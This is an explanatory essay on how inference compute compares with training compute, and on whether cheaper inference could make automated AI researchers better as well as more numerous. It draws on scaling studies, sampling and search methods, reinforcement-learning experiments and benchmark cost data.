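# Inference compute and the quality of automated AI researchers

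## Training compute, inference compute and the automated researcher

Inference compute, or runtime compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses each time it runs. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce the model. Since 2024, developers have released *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer and tend to answer better when the chain is longer. These models complicate the older question of what happens to AI progress once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. An *automated researcher*, an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher, runs on inference compute. When inference gets cheaper, a developer can afford more automated researchers and may also be able to afford better ones. Forecasts of an AI-driven acceleration usually either separate these two effects or merge them implicitly.

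### What training and running a model cost

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time by passing the preceding text through a network of *parameters*, the billions of numbers set during training, and picking a likely next token. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters during training to improve the model's outputs, but they stay fixed at inference.

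Researchers measure compute in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers mostly use *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three OOMs.

A common rule of thumb gives a feel for the sizes. Writing one token costs about two FLOP per parameter, and training costs about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training it costs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each token it writes afterwards costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the computation that went into training would pay for some 30 trillion tokens of output. If training took three months, the same chips could spend the next three months running about 300,000 copies of the model, each writing ten words a second. (Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text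 than when they train, so the real number would be lower.)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a similar figure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), probably hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model of that time. They expected many millions within a few years, because the number of copies grows with the size of the model. Doubling both the parameters and the training text quadruples the compute needed for training but only doubles the compute needed for each token, so the chips from the larger training run can support twice as many copies.

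### Two kinds of efficiency

Better software lowers the costs of both training and inference, though not always together. *Training efficiency* is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. *Runtime efficiency* is how little inference compute a model needs to do a given task at a given quality. A method that lets a model learn the same things from less text raises training efficiency but doesn't change the price of a token. Storing a finished model's parameters at lower precision makes each token cheaper without reducing the cost of the training run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "software" to mean everything except the computing hardware, including training algorithms, synthetic data, improvements made after the main training run and new ways of using runtime compute.

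OpenAI measured both training and inference efficiency for the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. The compute needed to run a system at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both efficiencies therefore doubled about every 15 or 16 months. The evidence for language models is messier. Forethought started with one estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months and another that the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months. It noted that the second also reflected cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and settled on a doubling time of about six months for both efficiencies. Epoch AI has since estimated, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that training efficiency grows around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

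Forecasters usually express training efficiency through *effective compute*, which is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for better software. If new methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that uses them counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP. The developer can use that gain to train an equally capable model with less compute or a more capable model with the same compute.

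Gains in training efficiency and runtime efficiency also arrive on different schedules. A developer has to train a new model before most training efficiency gains show up in its automated researchers, and training a leading model takes about three months. Runtime efficiency gains can apply to an existing model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* leaves runtime gains out of its calculations but names them as one way progress could be very fast without retraining from scratch.

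### The software feedback loop

Human researchers now improve AI software with growing help from AI. If AI systems did all of this work, the improved software would yield more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. This is the software feedback loop. The easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort than the last, which works against the loop.

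Forethought uses a toy model to show how these two forces work against each other. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of its running efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other. The table extends both versions by one doubling.

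| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (× 1.5) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions. In the tripling version, difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the other version, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In practice, physical limits on what a fixed stock of chips can do would eventually slow progress.

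The usual summary of the contest is the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). An r of 2 means that doubling the effort makes the software four times as good, while an r of 0.5 means that the effort has to quadruple for the software to double. With hardware fixed and research fully automated, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1 that factor is one, so growth is steady. The tripling version of the toy model corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the faster version to about 1.7.

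Progress can be fast whether r is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is still roughly a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

The same threshold drops out of a standard equation from growth economics, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems and E the research effort at a given moment. Then

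growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

where θ sets the overall pace, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort at the same moment. A λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, a shortfall known as the *parallelism penalty*. The returns r are λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, effort is simply the stock of compute, c, times the efficiency with which it runs researchers, so E = c × A. Substituting this gives

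growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

and with c held fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which is to say only if r is above 1.

Epoch AI defines A in this setting as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation produces. The equation does not distinguish between doubling the number of researchers and doubling how much each one gets done, since either would double the hours.

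### Smarter researchers and more researchers

In most accounts of *takeoff*, the period in which AI passes from partly automating research to far exceeding human researchers, training efficiency makes automated researchers smarter because it raises the effective compute behind each new model, while runtime efficiency makes them more numerous because the same chips can run more copies. Epoch AI describes the feedback loop as one in which AI systems get "smarter (or more numerous)" and adds in a note that the growth in numbers comes from inference efficiency, which is separate from the training efficiency that most studies measure. Forethought stipulates in its toy model that no researcher ever becomes more productive, so better software can only add copies.

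Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the same division into a much larger simulation. In it, AI can automate a task only once a large enough training run has produced a model capable of the task and there is enough runtime compute to run as many copies as the work requires. The second condition rarely delayed automation, because a developer able to train such a model would have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies.

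The two routes can reinforce each other even in the older picture. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer with twice the compute can both run more copies and train a larger model that produces more output per unit of inference compute. Total output more than doubles if prices hold steady. But the improvement in each copy still comes from training.

This was a reasonable simplification for a model that answers at once. Such a model costs about the same to ask an easy question as a hard one, and the obvious way to use cheaper tokens is to buy more answers. Even then there were exceptions. Davidson noted that letting a model produce many answers and submit the best one could stand in for a larger training run, and suggested that a hundred times the thinking time might make up for a run ten times too small.

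Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, made it normal to spend extra inference compute on a task. Each task now has a *thinking budget*, the number of tokens that a model may spend on it, in one chain of thought or over several attempts. Suppose a developer can afford a billion tokens a day for research and gives each task a million, which is enough for 1,000 tasks a day. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the developer can, for the same money, run 10,000 tasks at the old budget, 1,000 tasks with ten million tokens each, or something in between, such as 2,000 tasks with five million each. A takeoff model that turns runtime efficiency into extra copies includes only the first option.

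If a new model needs a hundred times as much inference for each task, the same chips can handle only one per cent as many tasks, as Toby Ord observes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Eth and Davidson consider a more extreme case, in which the first AI systems able to do all of AI research need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* questions an influential older estimate for the same reason. Holden Karnofsky had estimated that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number would be much smaller if the first such systems are as expensive to run as o3, the successor to o1, at its highest setting.

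For a given supply of tokens, running more automated researchers leaves fewer tokens for each one to think with. Greater runtime efficiency eases this limit, allowing more researchers, more thinking per researcher, or some of both.

### The argument

The case that cheaper inference improves automated researchers, and so speeds up the feedback loop, has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **More inference compute yields better performance.** A model that spends more tokens on a task, in one long chain of thought or over many attempts, does the task better.
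2. **The gain is large compared with what training compute buys.** The measure here is the *exchange rate*, the number of OOMs of inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. The lower it is, the more a larger thinking budget resembles a better-trained model.
3. **The gain extends to research, including judgment.** *Research judgment*, or research taste, is skill at choosing questions, designing experiments, predicting results and drawing conclusions. Longer thinking has to improve this as well as the writing of code and proofs.
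4. **Someone or something can recognise good outputs at tolerable cost.** Running a model many times helps only if a *verifier* (a test, a proof checker, an experiment, a person or another model) can decide which answer to keep.
5. **Better researchers are worth more than extra copies.** When tokens become cheaper, a developer gets more progress from at least some additional thinking per researcher than from spending all of the gain on additional researchers.
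6. **Therefore runtime efficiency raises the quality of automated researchers and strengthens the feedback loop.**

Premise 5 is included because the developer could always run more copies instead. Longer thinking could improve every researcher and still be a poor use of tokens if ten ordinary researchers got further than one who thought for ten times as long. The larger the parallelism penalty, the less an extra copy adds, and the easier it is for longer thinking to add more.

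In the toy model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of papers written per month, because it doubles the number of researchers. If premise 5 holds, each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the output of papers. In the version where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress would speed up only if output more than tripled with each doubling of efficiency. A single switch from short to long thinking improves the research only once and doesn't change the effect of later doublings. The loop becomes stronger only if each further fall in the price of a token keeps improving the research.

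## Three ways to spend inference compute: longer reasoning, more samples, search

Public evidence that more inference compute improves performance goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One showed accuracy rising with training compute, and the other showed it rising with the compute o1 used while working on the problems. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought.

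Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the horizontal axis of the training chart probably shows the compute for *reinforcement learning* (RL) rather than total training compute. In RL, which comes after the long first stage of learning from text, the model attempts problems and an algorithm makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. To plot total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 that each stopped partway through the first stage.

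OpenAI also tested o1 with multiple attempts per problem. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised accuracy to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor. A straight line on such a chart has the form

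score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is the inference compute per task and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose b is 10 and a model scores 50 at a cost of $1 per task. A score of 60 then costs $10, 70 costs $100 and 80 costs $1,000.

Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that when performance rises in a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, steady gains need exponentially more compute. Brute force, or repeatedly trying the same thing, also tends to need exponentially more compute. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axis of its o1 chart, so outsiders couldn't tell how much o1 improved on brute force. Ord guessed that it did improve, because otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

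A version of the next model, o3, was tuned for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. It scored 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% at its higher one. By the first estimates, the lower setting cost $20 per puzzle and the higher one about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve a puzzle for $3. Ord (2025) reported in April that the estimate for the lower setting had risen tenfold, which would put the higher one at around $30,000.

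Ord recommends looking at the whole curve. A method that cuts compute by a constant factor only slides the curve to the left. Raising the level at which the curve flattens, or making it steeper, is more valuable. Chess programs got a steeper curve from alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result. Pruning halves the exponent in the number of positions searched, so a search of a million positions shrinks to about a thousand.

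*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* makes the fair objection that some results have a threshold. If a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem and a $100 query can't, a shallow average slope is a weak argument against the expensive query.

The software feedback loop also makes the diminishing returns less of an obstacle. If better software repeatedly cuts the price of inference tenfold, a fixed budget buys ten times as much inference each time, and the score rises by another b points. An exponential fall in price therefore produces steady improvement for as long as the score stays linear in the logarithm of compute.

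### One longer chain of thought

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model write for longer before it answers. It can then build on intermediate results it has written down, or correct earlier mistakes. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its errors, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approach when the current one wasn't working.

A longer chain of reasoning takes more time and costs more money. The model can't write token 10,000 before token 9,999, so running extra copies on extra chips doesn't make the chain finish sooner. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours.

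The bill also grows faster than the length, because the model looks back over more text each time it writes a token. For a standard design, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the approximation

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

where the layers are the network's successive stages, the width is how many numbers represent each token inside it, and the context length is how much text the model has in front of it. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. By about 53,000 tokens of context, each new token costs twice as much as the first one did. Doubling the chain from there to 107,000 tokens multiplies its total cost by about 2.7. (Many recent models use designs that look back more selectively, which softens this.)

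Longer reasoning improves results only up to a point. *s1* (2025), an early study of scaling reasoning length, reached 57% on AIME with about 7,300 thinking tokens per problem. The methods it compared eventually stopped improving accuracy, or failed because they couldn't control the length of the reasoning or the model's context window filled up. Forethought suggests that extra inference helps most on tasks that have objectively checkable solutions, reward methodical reasoning, or take people a long time. Much research fits the last two descriptions better than the first.

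Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke this. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

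The DeepSeek figures come from a setup in which the model reasoned freely and the researchers ranked five answers to each question by length. Longer reasoning may be a symptom of errors there, since a model that has gone wrong tends to keep writing. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, DeepSeek R1's performance on this task did not fall in the same way. Claude Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused the decline.

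In another task from Gema and colleagues, one closer to research, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as they reasoned for longer, several models gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Giving the models a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to mislead 2025 models, and they found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Still, the failures show that a larger thinking budget isn't always better, especially when the model has no data to check its ideas against.

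### Many independent samples

A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. They can run in parallel, so with enough chips a hundred attempts take about as long as the slowest one. Brown and colleagues note that repeated sampling also costs less than the token count suggests, because chips process large batches more efficiently and the attempts can share some of the work on the prompt.

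*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem it follows from one line of probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, one attempt gives a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 1,000 give 99.996%.

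Brown and colleagues measured coverage on mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on most of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. The small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems with 10,000 attempts. More samples don't help if the chance of success on each attempt is zero, and the Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

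The formula predicts that the chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially. But the average improvement across a benchmark was much slower and usually followed a power law, with −log(coverage) falling roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard problems. The table illustrates this with an invented benchmark split equally among four levels of difficulty.

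| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

At each level of difficulty, the chance of solving a problem rises from near zero to near certainty as the number of attempts grows by a few orders of magnitude, but the rise starts at a different point for each level. Beyond ten attempts, the average success rate climbs by about 24 percentage points with each tenfold increase, nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

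If the problems' single-attempt success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k. Half remain unsolved after one attempt and 1% after 99. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), then −log(coverage), where coverage is the share of problems solved, falls as k^(−b) for large k, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Near full coverage, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the unsolved share. A benchmark with many very hard problems has a small b, and at b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

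The diminishing returns from drawing more samples come from running out of easier problems. A developer who cares about one problem faces the much steeper curve for that problem alone, although nobody may know in advance whether the chance that a single sample solves it is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

### Choosing among the samples

Coverage is useful only if someone can identify the right answer among the attempts. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of doing this without an automatic check. A *majority vote* takes the most common answer. *Best-of-n* takes the answer scored highest by a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. The third method weights the votes by those scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but raised the accuracy of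 the best selection method only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting is unreliable when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts and a wrong answer in 5%, extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. The gain from voting also varies a lot by subject. A vote over 64 attempts added nine points to o1's AIME score but less than one point on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions (77.3% to 78.0%).

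OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics show how much checking candidate answers matters. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which were selected using test cases and a learned score. It would have scored 156 if the submissions had been chosen at random from its candidate programs. With 10,000 submissions and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, but in that case the contest's own grader determined which submissions were best. Checking a research idea may require an experiment, which can easily take more compute than generating the idea.

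### Search and teams of agents

Repeated sampling wastes a whole attempt whenever one step goes wrong, whereas search checks the work along the way. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates the partial results, and the model continues from the best.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the classic example of search. As Forethought explains, the program's neural network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who was likely to win. The program used those estimates to decide which lines of play to explore, calling the network thousands of times. With search, the program played better than the network alone.

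Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so repeated sampling needs about 10,000 steps on average. With a perfect scorer after each step, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. But if the scorer picks the right continuation only 90% of the time and the search never backtracks, the model has a 35% chance of reaching a correct solution. Search saves a lot of compute when the scorer can judge unfinished work, which for many tasks is harder than judging a finished answer.

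Search takes both money and time. The model can explore alternative steps in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one has been scored. A wide, shallow search therefore takes little longer than repeated sampling, while a narrow, deep one can take as long as a single long chain of reasoning.

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) lists multi-turn correction separately from search. In multi-turn correction, a model revises a complete attempt after getting feedback, such as an error message from its program. Each revision adds waiting time. Brown and colleagues expected such feedback to improve on the results of their single-turn experiments, but to use more compute per attempt.

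A team of AI agents can combine all these methods. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. A lead agent divides a job among subagents, each of which reasons at length about its own part, and the lead agent then decides which results to pursue. Claude Fable 5 came with parallel subagents, according to *Behold Mythos!*. A team saves time only on work that its members can do independently. If two hours of a ten-hour job are steps that must be done in order, the job will take at least two hours however many agents work on it. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes variants of the best candidates so far, can apply the same branching and scoring to research ideas.

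### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find by luck, then the original base model limits what longer reasoning can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions at different numbers of attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

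Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the chains of thought behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one chain with sound reasoning. Distilled models, which had learned from a stronger model's chains of thought, did go beyond their base models.

Some 2026 experiments found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the one-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after RL, and reports that the base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. The paper still concludes that sustained RL can modestly improve reasoning.

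Other results suggest that the ceiling depends on how developers train the model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a partly trained model raised its scores with both one attempt and 32. The narrowing appeared when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, perhaps because it had less left to discover. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that training small models only to favour answers to which they already gave high probability brought limited gains, while rewarding correct answers brought much larger ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that RL with a suitable sequence of tasks can go beyond the base model. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as under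 debate.

Most of these experiments use small open models, so they provide little evidence about the far larger RL runs at leading developers. The comparison at hundreds of attempts also favors base models, because it assumes that checking each attempt is free and perfectly accurate. Success on the first attempt matters more for an automated researcher whose ideas are expensive to test. If RL raises the chance of success on one attempt, p, from 1% to 50%, one attempt is as likely to succeed as 69 attempts were before. This reduces inference compute by nearly two orders of magnitude, even if the model has learned nothing new. I expect the ceiling to matter most on problems that the base model would almost never solve, which may include the research problems that developers care about most.

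RL also makes models write longer chains of thought, so it is hard to tell gains from better training apart from gains from more inference. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* separates the two and attributes most of the initial improvement from base models to reasoning models to the longer thinking that RL made possible.

### Effort settings on current models

Developers now offer longer thinking as a setting. Claude Fable 5 had five effort levels, from low to max. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models at various settings on its Intelligence Index and records the cost per task. The index combines tests in areas such as coding, science and office work.

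Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for the first premise. In September, every effort level of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was on the cost frontier, meaning that no cheaper option matched its score. Each more expensive effort level therefore scored higher than the cheaper ones.

The same comparison shows how quickly the price of a given score can change. The three costs below are for one task, and the scores are relative to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model.

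| Model | Score relative to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | – | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 points lower | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max effort) | 1 point lower | $0.72 |

GPT-6 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Sol but cost three times as much. A week after Sol came out, its replacement gained four of those five points for 31% less money.

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In the coding tests of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used a third as many tokens. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much, so the cost per task was about the same.

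Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index at the end of October, so later scores can't be compared with earlier ones. On the new version, at max effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task.

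Claude Fable 5.2, at the expensive end, leads the index with a score of 65. According to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026), it took an average of 45 minutes per task, cost an average of $26.54, and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Anthropic also offers a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If writing tokens took up all of the 45 minutes, fast mode could cut the wait to 18 minutes and raise the cost to about $53.

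## How much training compute a unit of inference compute replaces

Higher effort settings on current models raise scores but also cost more. Premise 2 holds only if the gain is large compared with the gain from extra training.

### The exchange rate and the curve of equal performance

Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the inference compute it spends on each task. Many combinations of T and I lead to the same score, and together they form a curve of equal performance. The exchange rate, x, is then the rise in I, in OOMs, that makes up for a one-OOM fall in T. Where x is constant, the curve is

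log₁₀(T) + log₁₀(I) / x = constant

At an x of 1.4, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference compute to perform as well. Using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 10^(1/1.4), or about five, times as much training compute.

The rate x can also be calculated as the ratio of two slopes. If ten times the training compute adds 14 points to a score and ten times the inference compute adds 10, then x is 14/10, or 1.4.

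Both sides of the trade are ratios, so an x above 1 doesn't mean that replacing training with inference uses more compute in total. For example, a developer might cut a training run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and raise the inference per task from 10¹⁵ FLOP (5,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters) to 2.5 × 10¹⁶. This saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP once and adds 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to each task, so it reduces total compute if the model performs fewer than 375 million tasks.

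Training and inference compute can replace each other only over a limited range. Even a very well-trained model needs some compute to generate an answer, so more training can't reduce its inference compute below a certain floor. A weak model eventually stops improving, however much inference compute it uses. With training compute T on the horizontal axis and inference compute I on the vertical, the curve is almost vertical at the left, slopes down through the middle and is flat at the right, roughly like an L.

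### Early measurements

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to play Hex on boards of different sizes, and varied their inference compute by capping the tree of moves they search at between 1 and 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, each extra OOM of training compute made up for a 15-fold cut in inference compute, which is an x of 1.18. This held until the tree had shrunk to a single position, the minimum needed to choose a move.

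Jones had expected inference compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Hex is a favourable case, though, because the program can simulate any line of play exactly and can always determine who has won.

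Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed a wider range of techniques in 2023. The spans below are their estimates of how far each technique can trade one kind of compute for the other, as listed in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The last column divides the inference span by the training span.

| Technique | Training span (OOMs) | Inference span (OOMs) | Average x |
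|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search, as in Go and Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The survey's rule of thumb was that a technique saves about one order of magnitude (OOM) of either training or inference compute but requires somewhat more than one OOM of the other. The range over which they can be traded is widest when answers take little compute to check, but the rate is also worst, since replacing three OOMs of training compute takes a million times the inference compute. Developers can often combine several techniques to extend the range. The survey had no figures for chains of thought, which became the main technique a year later.

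Later work adds cases at both extremes. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) combines several methods, including letting a model look things up in training data as it answers. Together they improved results as much as at least an 11-fold increase in training compute would, though the gain varied by subject. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) describes running each token through layers of a trained model more than once, which has not yet saved compute overall. After five billion tokens of further training, a looped model matched an otherwise identical model without the loop that was trained on 1.18 times as many tokens. But the loop increased the compute needed for that training by 16–25%, and every token the model processes afterward also takes more compute.

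Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative early experiment on language models, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a small Google model extra inference compute on competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered only once. The small model either revised its answers in sequence or searched for a solution using a scorer that rated each step.

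Snell and colleagues made the total compute equal, training included. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. A developer who chooses the small model can spend the difference on thinking, multiplying its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. If the developer expects little use, the saving from training is spread over few answers and each one can have a lot of thinking. With M at 14, the small model gets 258 times its normal inference at an R of 0.16, 63 times at 0.79, and 16 times at 22.

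One answer from the large model takes 14 times as much compute as one from the small model. At an R of 22, the two models therefore use almost the same amount of compute on each question, while at an R of 0.16 the small model uses 18 times as much as the large one. If the two models tied at an R of 0.16, x would be about 1.1.

The result depended on the difficulty of the question, which the researchers measured by how often the small model succeeded in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions the small model did better even when R was 22, so the larger model's extra training added almost nothing. On the hardest questions extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better. On questions of medium difficulty, the small model usually did better when R was low.

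The comparison somewhat favored the small model. It had special training in revising and checking, the larger model got only one attempt, and the compute used to grade difficulty wasn't counted. But better use of inference compute lowers x. Choosing the method according to difficulty let the small model match simple best-of-n selection with as little as a quarter of the samples. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds much the same pattern in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. In that model, extra inference beats extra training if the scorer is accurate and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

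### Measurements from reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published benchmark scores to study how much training compute inference compute can replace. It aims to find out whether longer thinking by models could undermine a proposed international cap on training compute. The study combines Artificial Analysis' benchmark runs with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It sorts models into bands by training compute, splits each band into groups by the number of tokens used, and averages the ten best scores in each group.

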